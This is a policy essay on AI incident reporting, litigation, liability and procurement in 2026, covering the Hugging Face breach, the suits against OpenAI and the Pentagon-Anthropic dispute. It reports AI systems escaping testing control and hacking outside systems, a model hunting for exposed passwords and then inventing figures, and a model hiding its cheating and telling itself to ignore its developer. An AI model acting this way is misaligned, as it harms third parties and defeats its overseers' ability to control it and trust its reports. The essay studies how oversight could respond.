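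Such a rule would still reflect what was known in 2026. It would not cover a dangerous model that never touched an outside system, just as SB 53 did not cover a break-in without casualties. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) has a similar gap. It argues that frontier AI, like aviation and civilian nuclear power, is a sector that could threaten national security, but it proposes compulsory reporting only for incidents after deployment. The main model in the Hugging Face case was never deployed, so even this fairly demanding proposal could have missed much of what happened.

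Governments can allow for unexpected failures by accepting reports that no rule requires. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommends combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones and with reports from the public. A voluntary channel doesn't need a complete list of dangers, because people can report anything that looks wrong, but they need a reason to use it.

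### What aviation offers people who report

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to close that gap. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others use it to report mistakes and close calls. The Federal Aviation Administration pays for the system, but NASA runs it, so people don't have to admit mistakes to the agency that can punish them. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares its findings.

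The aviation agency generally can't use these reports to penalise the people who filed them, except when they involve accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can also usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the agency learns of the violation from another source. Deliberate violations don't qualify. The regulator gives up some penalties in exchange for learning about problems before they cause deaths.

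The system handles roughly 100,000 reports a year, but NASA employs people who know aviation to read them. Near-miss reporting therefore still requires expertise, though one group of specialists can serve a whole industry. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine cases from safety-critical industries and separates three choices: who receives the reports, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens afterwards. A state could therefore have a university centre read near-miss reports while the Attorney General handled violations.

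Aviation's approach of removing names from incident reports would be harder to apply to frontier AI. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so removing a name usually protects the person who reported. If a report describes an unreleased model coordinating hundreds of agents, a reader in the industry could probably guess the company. An engineer's report may also expose an employer to a lawsuit, whereas a pilot is reporting a personal mistake.

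Protection for the company itself would need more conditions. Leniency would have served the public well if OpenAI had reported its June 27 alert and stopped the test, but if it had reported the alert and continued, a safe harbour would have protected the decision that most needed scrutiny. Aviation's exception for deliberate violations offers a starting point, but someone would have to decide whether continuing a test after a particular alert was reckless.

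### GovAI's seven recommendations

In its brief of September 18, 2026, GovAI observes that the public had learned of recent incidents through independent researchers, government evaluators and voluntary company disclosures, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. The table compares the brief's recommendations with the Hugging Face case.

| GovAI's recommendation | What it could have changed |
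|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | OpenAI would have had a duty to report without anyone getting hurt |
| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | The duty would have covered the internal research model, and perhaps the warnings in May and June |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious events | Investigators wouldn't have needed OpenAI's invitation or accepted its limits on their questions |
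| Make it more reliable to trace an agent to its source | Hugging Face might have known whose agents they were when it announced the attack |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | OpenAI would have had less discretion over which records survived |
| Try out safe harbours for candid, early reports | OpenAI would have had less to fear from reporting a puzzling alert |
| Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do, and share the lessons | Other companies could have looked for the same behaviour in their own tests |

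The last recommendation would have been useful almost at once. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. California's incident reports are confidential, so they wouldn't have spread a warning among the companies, and GovAI notes that the EU doesn't require developers to routinely share lessons either.

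Officials would need very different amounts of expertise for these changes. Once a specialist has decided which logs matter, anyone can check whether a company kept the required ones. Tracing agents requires a technical method that works across companies, even when an agent tries to hide. Checking that a company has fixed a failure may be hardest, because the official has to know whether the fix would also stop a slightly different attack.

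The recommendations also depend on one another. If developers had to report near misses but not keep records, investigators would have little to examine beyond the report itself. Requiring reports without offering any protection would encourage staff not to look too closely for problems, much as negligence law can discourage a company from documenting its risks.

### OpenAI's voluntary framework

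Two days before GovAI's brief, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of earlier misbehaviour. The framework defines misalignment as behaviour that doesn't match a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. This definition is much broader than SB 53's because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt and it includes behaviour during training and testing.

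Any employee can flag a possible case for the safety and alignment teams, which assign it to one of three tracks:

- If a case needs little further investigation, OpenAI aims to publish it within six business days.
- If a case needs a minor investigation, the target is 12 business days.
- If a case is complex, particularly if it involves third parties, there is no fixed timetable.

OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident would have gone on the slowest track (The Korea Times, *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, 2026), so the most serious known case would have had no deadline. One reason to wait is that publishing details too early could expose a victim that hasn't yet secured its systems. OpenAI may issue an initial notice while it investigates (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026), but it doesn't promise one. A law could require that first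 notice and let the details wait.

The six reports show the kinds of incident a broad definition covers. In two cases, models uploaded files to public websites to cite or share them. In another, a model searched for exposed passwords to online services, and when it still couldn't get the earnings figures a user wanted, it made them up. It is unclear whether any of these would have been reportable in California.

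One case comes closer to the fourth category in SB 53. During training, an unreleased model wrote instructions into the summaries it used to continue its own work, including directions to ignore the developer's messages and hide its cheating. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. Because this happened outside any test designed to provoke deception, the legal question would be whether it demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk. An official would struggle to answer that from a short, plain statement, and OpenAI might also struggle to answer it.

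The earliest of OpenAI's six cases dates from October 2025, about 11 months before the company published it. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI admits that its earlier disclosures were "ad hoc" and warns that the new reports don't show how often models misbehave. Its technical staff will still decide which cases become public. An employee who disagrees can appeal to senior leaders, but the framework gives outsiders no role in the decision.

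Legislators could copy OpenAI's definition and take that decision away from the company. They would then have to either find people to do the sorting its safety teams do now, or ask the company for its full list of cases and have a few specialists examine a random sample of those it chose not to publish.

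## Can courts judge AI harm without technical rules?

California's emergency office decided that the Hugging Face break-in didn't meet SB 53's threshold for a report, but the state still sued OpenAI over it. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta filed a complaint in San Francisco Superior Court under two laws that apply to all kinds of businesses. No court has ruled on his allegations.

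One of the two laws is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI assured the public that it tested its experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. A judge can compare the assurances with the conduct, much as an official would under SB 53, except that any public statement can count, even a blog post that no law required.

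The other ground is public nuisance, meaning conduct that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* summarises the state's argument that unsafe testing could harm companies, public bodies and people online more than it benefits society. A state could bring this claim even against a company that had promised nothing. But it will probably require more technical evidence. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws, and a judge will need experts to say whether a competent engineer would have spotted those flaws in time.

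California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, return money or property it gained through them and give up any resulting profits. It also seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and it names two OpenAI companies. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each company, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted each misled customer as a violation, a million customers would bring the penalty to $2.5 billion for each company.

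The orders about future conduct probably matter more than the money, and they would raise the technical questions again. If a judge ordered OpenAI to monitor its tests properly, someone would have to define proper monitoring. The court could take the terms from the parties' experts or appoint an outside monitor. Either way, a case brought under an ordinary law about honest business could produce a technical rule for one company.

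The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the detailed reports the company had published, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals. His point about other laboratories is a weak answer to the charge of misleading people. It may help OpenAI more against the nuisance claim, if the court considers what other developers were doing at the time.

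### What the subpoena produced

OpenAI admitted to the California Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure the state included in its complaint. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. OpenAI decided what counted as a loss of control, and the figure doesn't mean there were 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Still, the state's lawyers didn't need a machine-learning team to ask for this figure, which California's reporting law had not produced.

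California Attorney General Bonta's office had served OpenAI with a subpoena by the beginning of October. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents in general terms. It accuses OpenAI of thwarting the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents the company knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to.

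A Canadian regulator has waited longer for information. In February 2026, an 18-year-old ChatGPT user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and the province's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI about the killer's use of the chatbot. OpenAI didn't comply, so the commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce documents. By the end of October, OpenAI had asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

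The power to demand evidence partly substitutes for expertise because it gives the state some of the information the company holds. But a lawyer who receives a stack of redacted files can't easily tell what is missing or what the rest means. If the state sues, its lawyers can also question OpenAI's engineers under oath, ask a judge to penalise the company for withholding records, and hire experts for one case instead of keeping them on staff. Bonta may therefore learn more from suing than he did from the subpoenas, if the case doesn't settle first.

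### What an injured person has to prove

A state that sues over a public nuisance doesn't have to trace one person's injury to one conversation with a chatbot, but a private plaintiff usually does. In a negligence case, the plaintiff must show that the company owed them a duty of care and fell short of it, that this caused the harm, and that the law compensates harm of that kind. In a product liability case, the plaintiff must show that a defect in the product's design or warnings, instead of carelessness, caused them harm.

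| What the plaintiff must show | Why AI makes it harder | Evidence a jury can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care (negligence) | A user often does the harm, and the victim may never have dealt with the developer | Staff reviews of an account that the company had flagged |
| Defect (product liability) | A court may see a chatbot as a service, and its answers vary from one conversation to the next | The company's own rules for how the model should behave |
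| Causation | The user may have had other troubles, and nobody can rerun events with a safer model | Chat logs, and a record of what the user did next |
| Damage | Some harm is purely psychological or financial | Medical records and accounts |

The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits are largely about whether OpenAI had a duty to warn the police. OpenAI's safety system flagged the killer's conversations about gun violence, and the company closed the account in June 2025 without telling the police. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports 41 suits by survivors, victims' relatives, the province and the local school district. The plaintiffs say that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold for calling the police.

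A jury could decide who was right about that threat without knowing anything about machine learning. But a judge must first decide whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone. One plaintiff relies on a duty California imposes on psychotherapists to protect third parties. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. In a Florida case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI also argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

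OpenAI has two further defences in the Tumbler Ridge cases. It argues that ChatGPT is a changing online service rather than a static product, which would defeat the product liability claims if the court agreed. It also argues that conversations with AI deserve the same constitutional protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). Both are legal arguments that judges are equipped to settle, but they could end the cases before a jury considers whether OpenAI behaved reasonably.

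### Proving a defect from the company's own rulebook

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after gradually stopping her seizure medicine. Her parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a 25-day plan for stopping it and told her to keep the plan from her doctor. Their lawyers cite the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for its models' behaviour, as evidence that a safer design was possible. Users can't override its rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but its guidance against regulated medical advice carries less authority. The family argues that OpenAI knew how to build a firm limit and chose not to for medicine, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

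A juror can understand this without learning how anyone trains a model, but it is less conclusive than it sounds. A firmer written rule doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. A model that refused to discuss medicines might also deprive many people of useful answers, since OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week. A jury comparing the two designs would have to estimate both effects, and OpenAI has most of the data. The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI hadn't answered them in court when the suit became public.

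Other families use criminal law in a similar way. A San Francisco court is handling twelve ChatGPT cases together, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of them. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In four, the plaintiffs rely on negligence per se, a doctrine under which breaking a safety law can itself show a lack of care. They cite California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. This gives the court a standard that legislators wrote long before chatbots existed, but it must still decide whether a company can "deliberately" encourage suicide through software.

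### Causation, and a limit of statistics

American civil courts generally ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose 100,000 people in poor mental health use a chatbot for a year, and 30 have a breakdown, when 20 would have had one without it. The chatbot caused ten breakdowns, but each of the 30 people has a one-in-three chance of being among the ten. If all 30 sued and statistics were the only evidence, they would all lose. If there had been 50 breakdowns, the chance would be 60%, and all 50 could win, including the 20 who would have had a breakdown anyway.

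Chat logs can help a court tell these people apart, which may make AI cases easier in this respect than older ones such as smoking suits, where lawyers have no comparable record. But a log shows only what the chatbot wrote and the user typed, and a jury still has to guess what the user would have done otherwise. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August 2025. His family says ChatGPT had fed his delusions, but he had also been through a divorce and struggled with alcohol. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg let the suit for Soelberg's estate continue alongside one for his mother's estate, partly because the two deaths may have had different causes.

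A claim can fail because of the type of harm, even when nobody disputes the cause. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York dismissed claims that a gambling company's design had caused addiction, holding that the state's product liability law requires a physical injury. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, predicts that AI companies will use similar limits if they lose the early arguments about free speech and immunity.

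### Eight states sue over ChatGPT

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Florida had brought the first such suit in June. The eight states claim that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety and created a public nuisance by endangering residents' health. California relied on the same two arguments a month later. The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* describes allegations that the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

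The states avoid much of the difficulty over causation by suing over deception, since they can challenge OpenAI's safety claims without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. A court would find it far harder to handle one of the orders they seek, which would bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). Specialists have no agreed test for such alignment, so a judge who granted the order would have to adopt some expert's test or accept OpenAI's word.

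Judges have so far ruled mainly on preliminary points. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida let claims of defective design and failure to warn proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about another company's chatbot. The court wasn't prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Lawyers disagree about whether it classed the chatbot as a product. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reads the ruling as doing so for those claims, while the defence-side article on Mondaq considers the question still open. The case settled before a further ruling could clarify the point.

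A ruling on social media may be a better guide. A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a child, and in June 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Meta expects to win on appeal. The judge distinguished the platforms' design from their content, which federal law and the First Amendment often protect. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* predicts that plaintiffs will describe AI harms in the same way. The line between design and content is harder to draw for a chatbot, because its design produces the words.

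### Europe's presumptions

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, changes the burden of proof directly. It covers products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. Software counts as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it online, so a European court won't have to spend much time on OpenAI's distinction between a product and a service. As under the older rules, the injured person doesn't need to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

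Suppose a European user falls ill after following a chatbot's advice about medicine. The claim could then go through these steps:

1. The user presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. It can also require the company to present that evidence in an easily understandable form.
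2. If the company doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the user proves that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal use.
3. Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the harm if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
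4. If the user still faces excessive difficulty because of technical complexity, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided the user shows that what they can't fully prove is at least likely.
5. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The second step reduces what a company gains by withholding records. Bonta says OpenAI's refusals left California unable to see the full extent of the problem. If a company refused in the same way in a European product liability case, the court would presume that its product was defective, and the company would have to produce evidence to rebut that. American judges can also penalise a party that defies an order to produce evidence, but the European presumption is more predictable.

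The fourth step helps victims who have the logs but still can't explain the model. Under the directive's preamble, they don't have to describe an AI system's specific characteristics or explain how those make causation harder to prove. They still have to show that a defect or causal link is likely, and a one-in-three chance like the one in the breakdown example probably wouldn't be enough. Courts in different countries may disagree about when a difficulty is "excessive".

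Only individuals can claim, and the directive compensates only some kinds of damage.

| Harm | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A user dies or falls ill after following a chatbot's advice | Yes, including a medically recognised psychological illness |
| An agent deletes someone's family photographs | Yes, as a loss of personal data |
| An agent loses a user's savings | No, because the loss is purely financial |
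| A hiring system discriminates against an applicant | No |
| An agent exposes someone's health records | No, if the loss of privacy is the only harm |
| Agents break into a company's servers | No, because companies can't claim |

Hugging Face would therefore have no claim under the directive, even if OpenAI had already put the internal research model on the market. The directive also excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Information alone doesn't count as a product, so a developer may argue that bad advice is information and not a defect in its software.

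Claims over new kinds of failure face another obstacle. A manufacturer can generally escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. An AI developer whose model failed in an unprecedented way would probably try this defence. The court would then have to decide what the best specialists could have known, which is a highly technical question.

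The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have applied to fault-based claims, for which national law often compensates companies as well as individuals and may cover purely financial loss or discrimination. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and completed the withdrawal that October. Claimants seeking compensation for financial loss or discrimination alone must still rely on each country's ordinary rules of proof.

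### Are insurers pricing the risk or avoiding it?

Insurance could make liability work better for harms that a developer can't pay for, but only if insurers are willing to sell it, and many are at least preparing not to. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. If an insurer adopts the broadest one, a business's general liability policy won't cover injury or property damage arising from generative AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to approve AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its own.

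Other insurers do price AI risk, mostly for companies that use models. Armilla, a start-up working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, began offering cover in 2025 for claims caused by chatbots that perform worse than they did when Armilla assessed them. An insurer can measure a fall in accuracy from 95% to 85%, but it has far less information for pricing the risk that a swarm of agents escapes.

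Developers seem to have little insurance against large losses. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of coverage for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the amount much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the $1 billion in property damage that marks a catastrophic risk under the state laws.

### Waiting for a verdict

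California sued four months after the attack on Hugging Face, which is quick for a government, but the rest of the litigation will be slower. The next hearing in the Tumbler Ridge cases, on December 17, comes ten months after the shooting and concerns where to try the cases and whether to unseal records. OpenAI says British Columbia's courts are better placed to hear them and that the witnesses and records are there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The province answers that the most important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's internal reviews, is in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*). In May 2026, the National Law Review article predicted that the main legal questions about chatbots would probably reach appeal courts before the end of the decade.

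By then the products will have changed several times. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model in the Wan case, from its consumer app the day after she died. A verdict against OpenAI could still compensate her family and make other developers more careful, but it would concern a model that the public no longer uses.

A verdict also might not show those developers what to do. A jury that found GPT-4o defective might think it should have refused to discuss doses, should have told Wan to see her neurologist, or was too agreeable, and jurors don't usually have to explain which. Another trial judge could reach a different result, and a settlement leaves no ruling. Appeal courts can turn a series of such cases into a standard, but for catastrophic harm that would mean waiting for several catastrophes.

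Deception cases give companies a clearer lesson, because a company can see which of its statements a court found misleading. It could then improve its conduct, but many lawyers would advise it to promise less instead. The disclosure laws only partly prevent this, because large developers must publish a safety framework but can choose what to promise in it.

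## Can a government set terms as a customer?

A company that loses a deception case may respond by promising less, but a customer can refuse to buy until it gets the promise it wants. An agency writes a requirement into its invitation to bid or its contract, and a supplier that wants the work certifies that it complies. If the supplier breaks the term, the agency can end the contract.

In the United States, a false certificate can also lead to a suit under the False Claims Act. A supplier that knowingly claims money it isn't entitled to can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Private people can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what they recover, so an engineer who knows a promised test never took place has a financial reason to come forward. The law covers recklessness as well as lies, but not honest mistakes, such as a company sincerely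 misjudging its own model.

Procurement suits a government that lacks specialists because the supplier has to produce the evidence that its product is safe. An official who finds that evidence weak can often buy from another supplier without having to prove in court that the product is dangerous. Agencies can already write contracts, so they don't need a new statute.

### Terms that an ordinary contracting officer can check

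The White House's budget office has issued two memoranda on buying AI. M-25-22, from April 2025, tells agencies to avoid getting locked in to one supplier and to stop suppliers from training public models on agencies' non-public data without consent. M-26-04, from December 2025, covers language models and carries out President Trump's order against "woke AI". It requires the models agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and tells agencies to obtain certain documents from suppliers.

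In March 2026, the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for much of the US federal government, proposed an AI contract clause that would let agencies use a supplier's AI for any lawful government purpose. In Europe, public buyers can add voluntary model clauses to their AI contracts, with a fuller version for systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk.

| Instrument | What a contracting officer can check | What needs a specialist |
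|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 | That the contract bars training on agency data and lets the agency take its data elsewhere | Whether the supplier has trained on the data anyway |
| M-26-04 | That the supplier has delivered its acceptable-use policy, a document describing the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs | Whether the model is truthful and neutral |
| GSA's proposed clause | That the licence allows every lawful use | Whether the model can do a particular job reliably |
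| EU model clauses for high-risk systems | That the supplier has handed over its technical documentation | Whether its risk management is any good |

The neutrality term is the hardest to apply. A model might treat both political parties alike on one set of questions and favour one of them on another, and specialists don't agree on which set to use. Without an agreed test, a careful supplier would struggle to be sure that its model was unbiased. A prosecutor would also find it difficult to prove that a supplier knew its model was biased.

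### What the Pentagon and Anthropic each demanded

The most serious dispute over an AI contract so far has been about what the buyer could do with the model. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

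That autumn, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in all the department's contracts to buy AI. At a meeting on February 24, he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

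The department mainly argued that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful military operations can go ahead. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. That would work poorly in the middle of a battle. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeal, objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Unlike Anthropic, elected officials answer to the public for a war.

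Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company wasn't second-guessing commanders. It believed that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

His argument about weapons is technical, and the department could have had specialists test it. His argument about surveillance is political, and Congress would be a better place to settle it than a sales contract. But either side could reasonably have walked away from the deal, and in an ordinary purchase that would have ended the dispute.

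### From refusing to buy to a blacklist

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Defense Department up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even if the work had nothing to do with defence. In early March, the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes.

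The effects spread beyond the Pentagon. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began cutting off access within days. More than 100 corporate customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, and one of its partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, and the results conflict.

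| Court | Statute | Ruling | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal district court, San Francisco | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Unlawful (August 27, 2026) | The government may not enforce this designation, the order to federal agencies or the ban on unrelated business |
| Federal appeals court, Washington | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Lawful, by 2 votes to 1 (September 25, 2026) | The department may remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work |

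In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond first. She also found that Anthropic didn't fit the statute's definition of a risk, which is that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. She rejected one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She stressed that the department could choose any AI supplier.

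The Washington judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, but they were applying a different statute, which they didn't think required a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority noted Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, and held that the department could reasonably fear the company would design the model to refuse work the contract allowed. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* explains that a restriction could count as a supply chain risk because the statute covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority took "manipulate" to mean arrange, operate or control.

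Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a reason for blacklisting (Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor (CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*).

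Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on November 18. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

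The majority's reading could make government buyers less well informed. A supplier that openly says its model isn't fit for some task would risk being designated as well as losing the sale. Some suppliers would presumably keep quiet about such limits, and an agency without specialists needs to hear about them more than most customers do.

### How much is the government's business worth?

If Anthropic had received the full $200 million evenly over two years, the agreement would have brought in $25 million a quarter. The company's total revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when the dispute came to a head. That estimate subtracts second-quarter revenue of $11.56 billion, reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, from first-half revenue of $16.3 billion, reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

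| Possible loss to Anthropic | Amount | Compared with its revenue |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter of the contract, early 2026 | $25 million | 0.5% of first-quarter revenue |
| One quarter of the contract, late 2026 | $25 million | 0.15% of third-quarter revenue |
| The whole contract | $200 million | About 26 hours of third-quarter revenue |
| Triple damages, if the government had paid the full $200 million and got nothing of value | $600 million | A little over three days of third-quarter revenue |

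Even the worst false-claims verdict on this contract would therefore have cost Anthropic less than a week's revenue, excluding the penalties for each claim. Anthropic stood to lose more than these figures show, because a government contract also brings prestige and other customers, but spending alone gave the department little power over the company.

The blacklist put far more revenue at risk. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that meant $2 billion, the loss would be 20 times what the contract could bring in a year. Anthropic had a reason to make the estimate high. When the Washington court refused to suspend the designation in April, it described the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one company's finances, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States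 Department of War*.

Investors don't seem to have been very worried either. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on November 19, while the designation was still in place (Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*).

Ordinary bargaining got Anthropic to give up most of its restrictions before anyone threatened it. The threats and the blacklist didn't get it to give up the last two. The government's strongest pressure came from its power over other companies' dealings with Anthropic. Lin treated the use of that power as state punishment and not as a customer's choice, so it had to satisfy constitutional limits that don't apply to buying elsewhere.

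A customer's leverage also depends on the supplier's size. A start-up with $50 million in revenue might change its whole product to win a $100 million contract. But the most dangerous models are more likely to come from a company with $100 million in revenue a day.

### When the buyer needs the supplier

Hegseth told Anthropic at a meeting in February that the department had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. He was partly right, since Google, OpenAI and xAI had each received agreements with the same $200 million ceiling in 2025. Yet at that meeting he also threatened to use a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

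The Pentagon couldn't drop Claude at once. It gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and it used the company's models in operations against Iran even after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In April, senior White House officials and Amodei were discussing how to work together on Mythos, an Anthropic model that is particularly good at finding software vulnerabilities. Lin found it hard to reconcile this with a genuine fear of sabotage.

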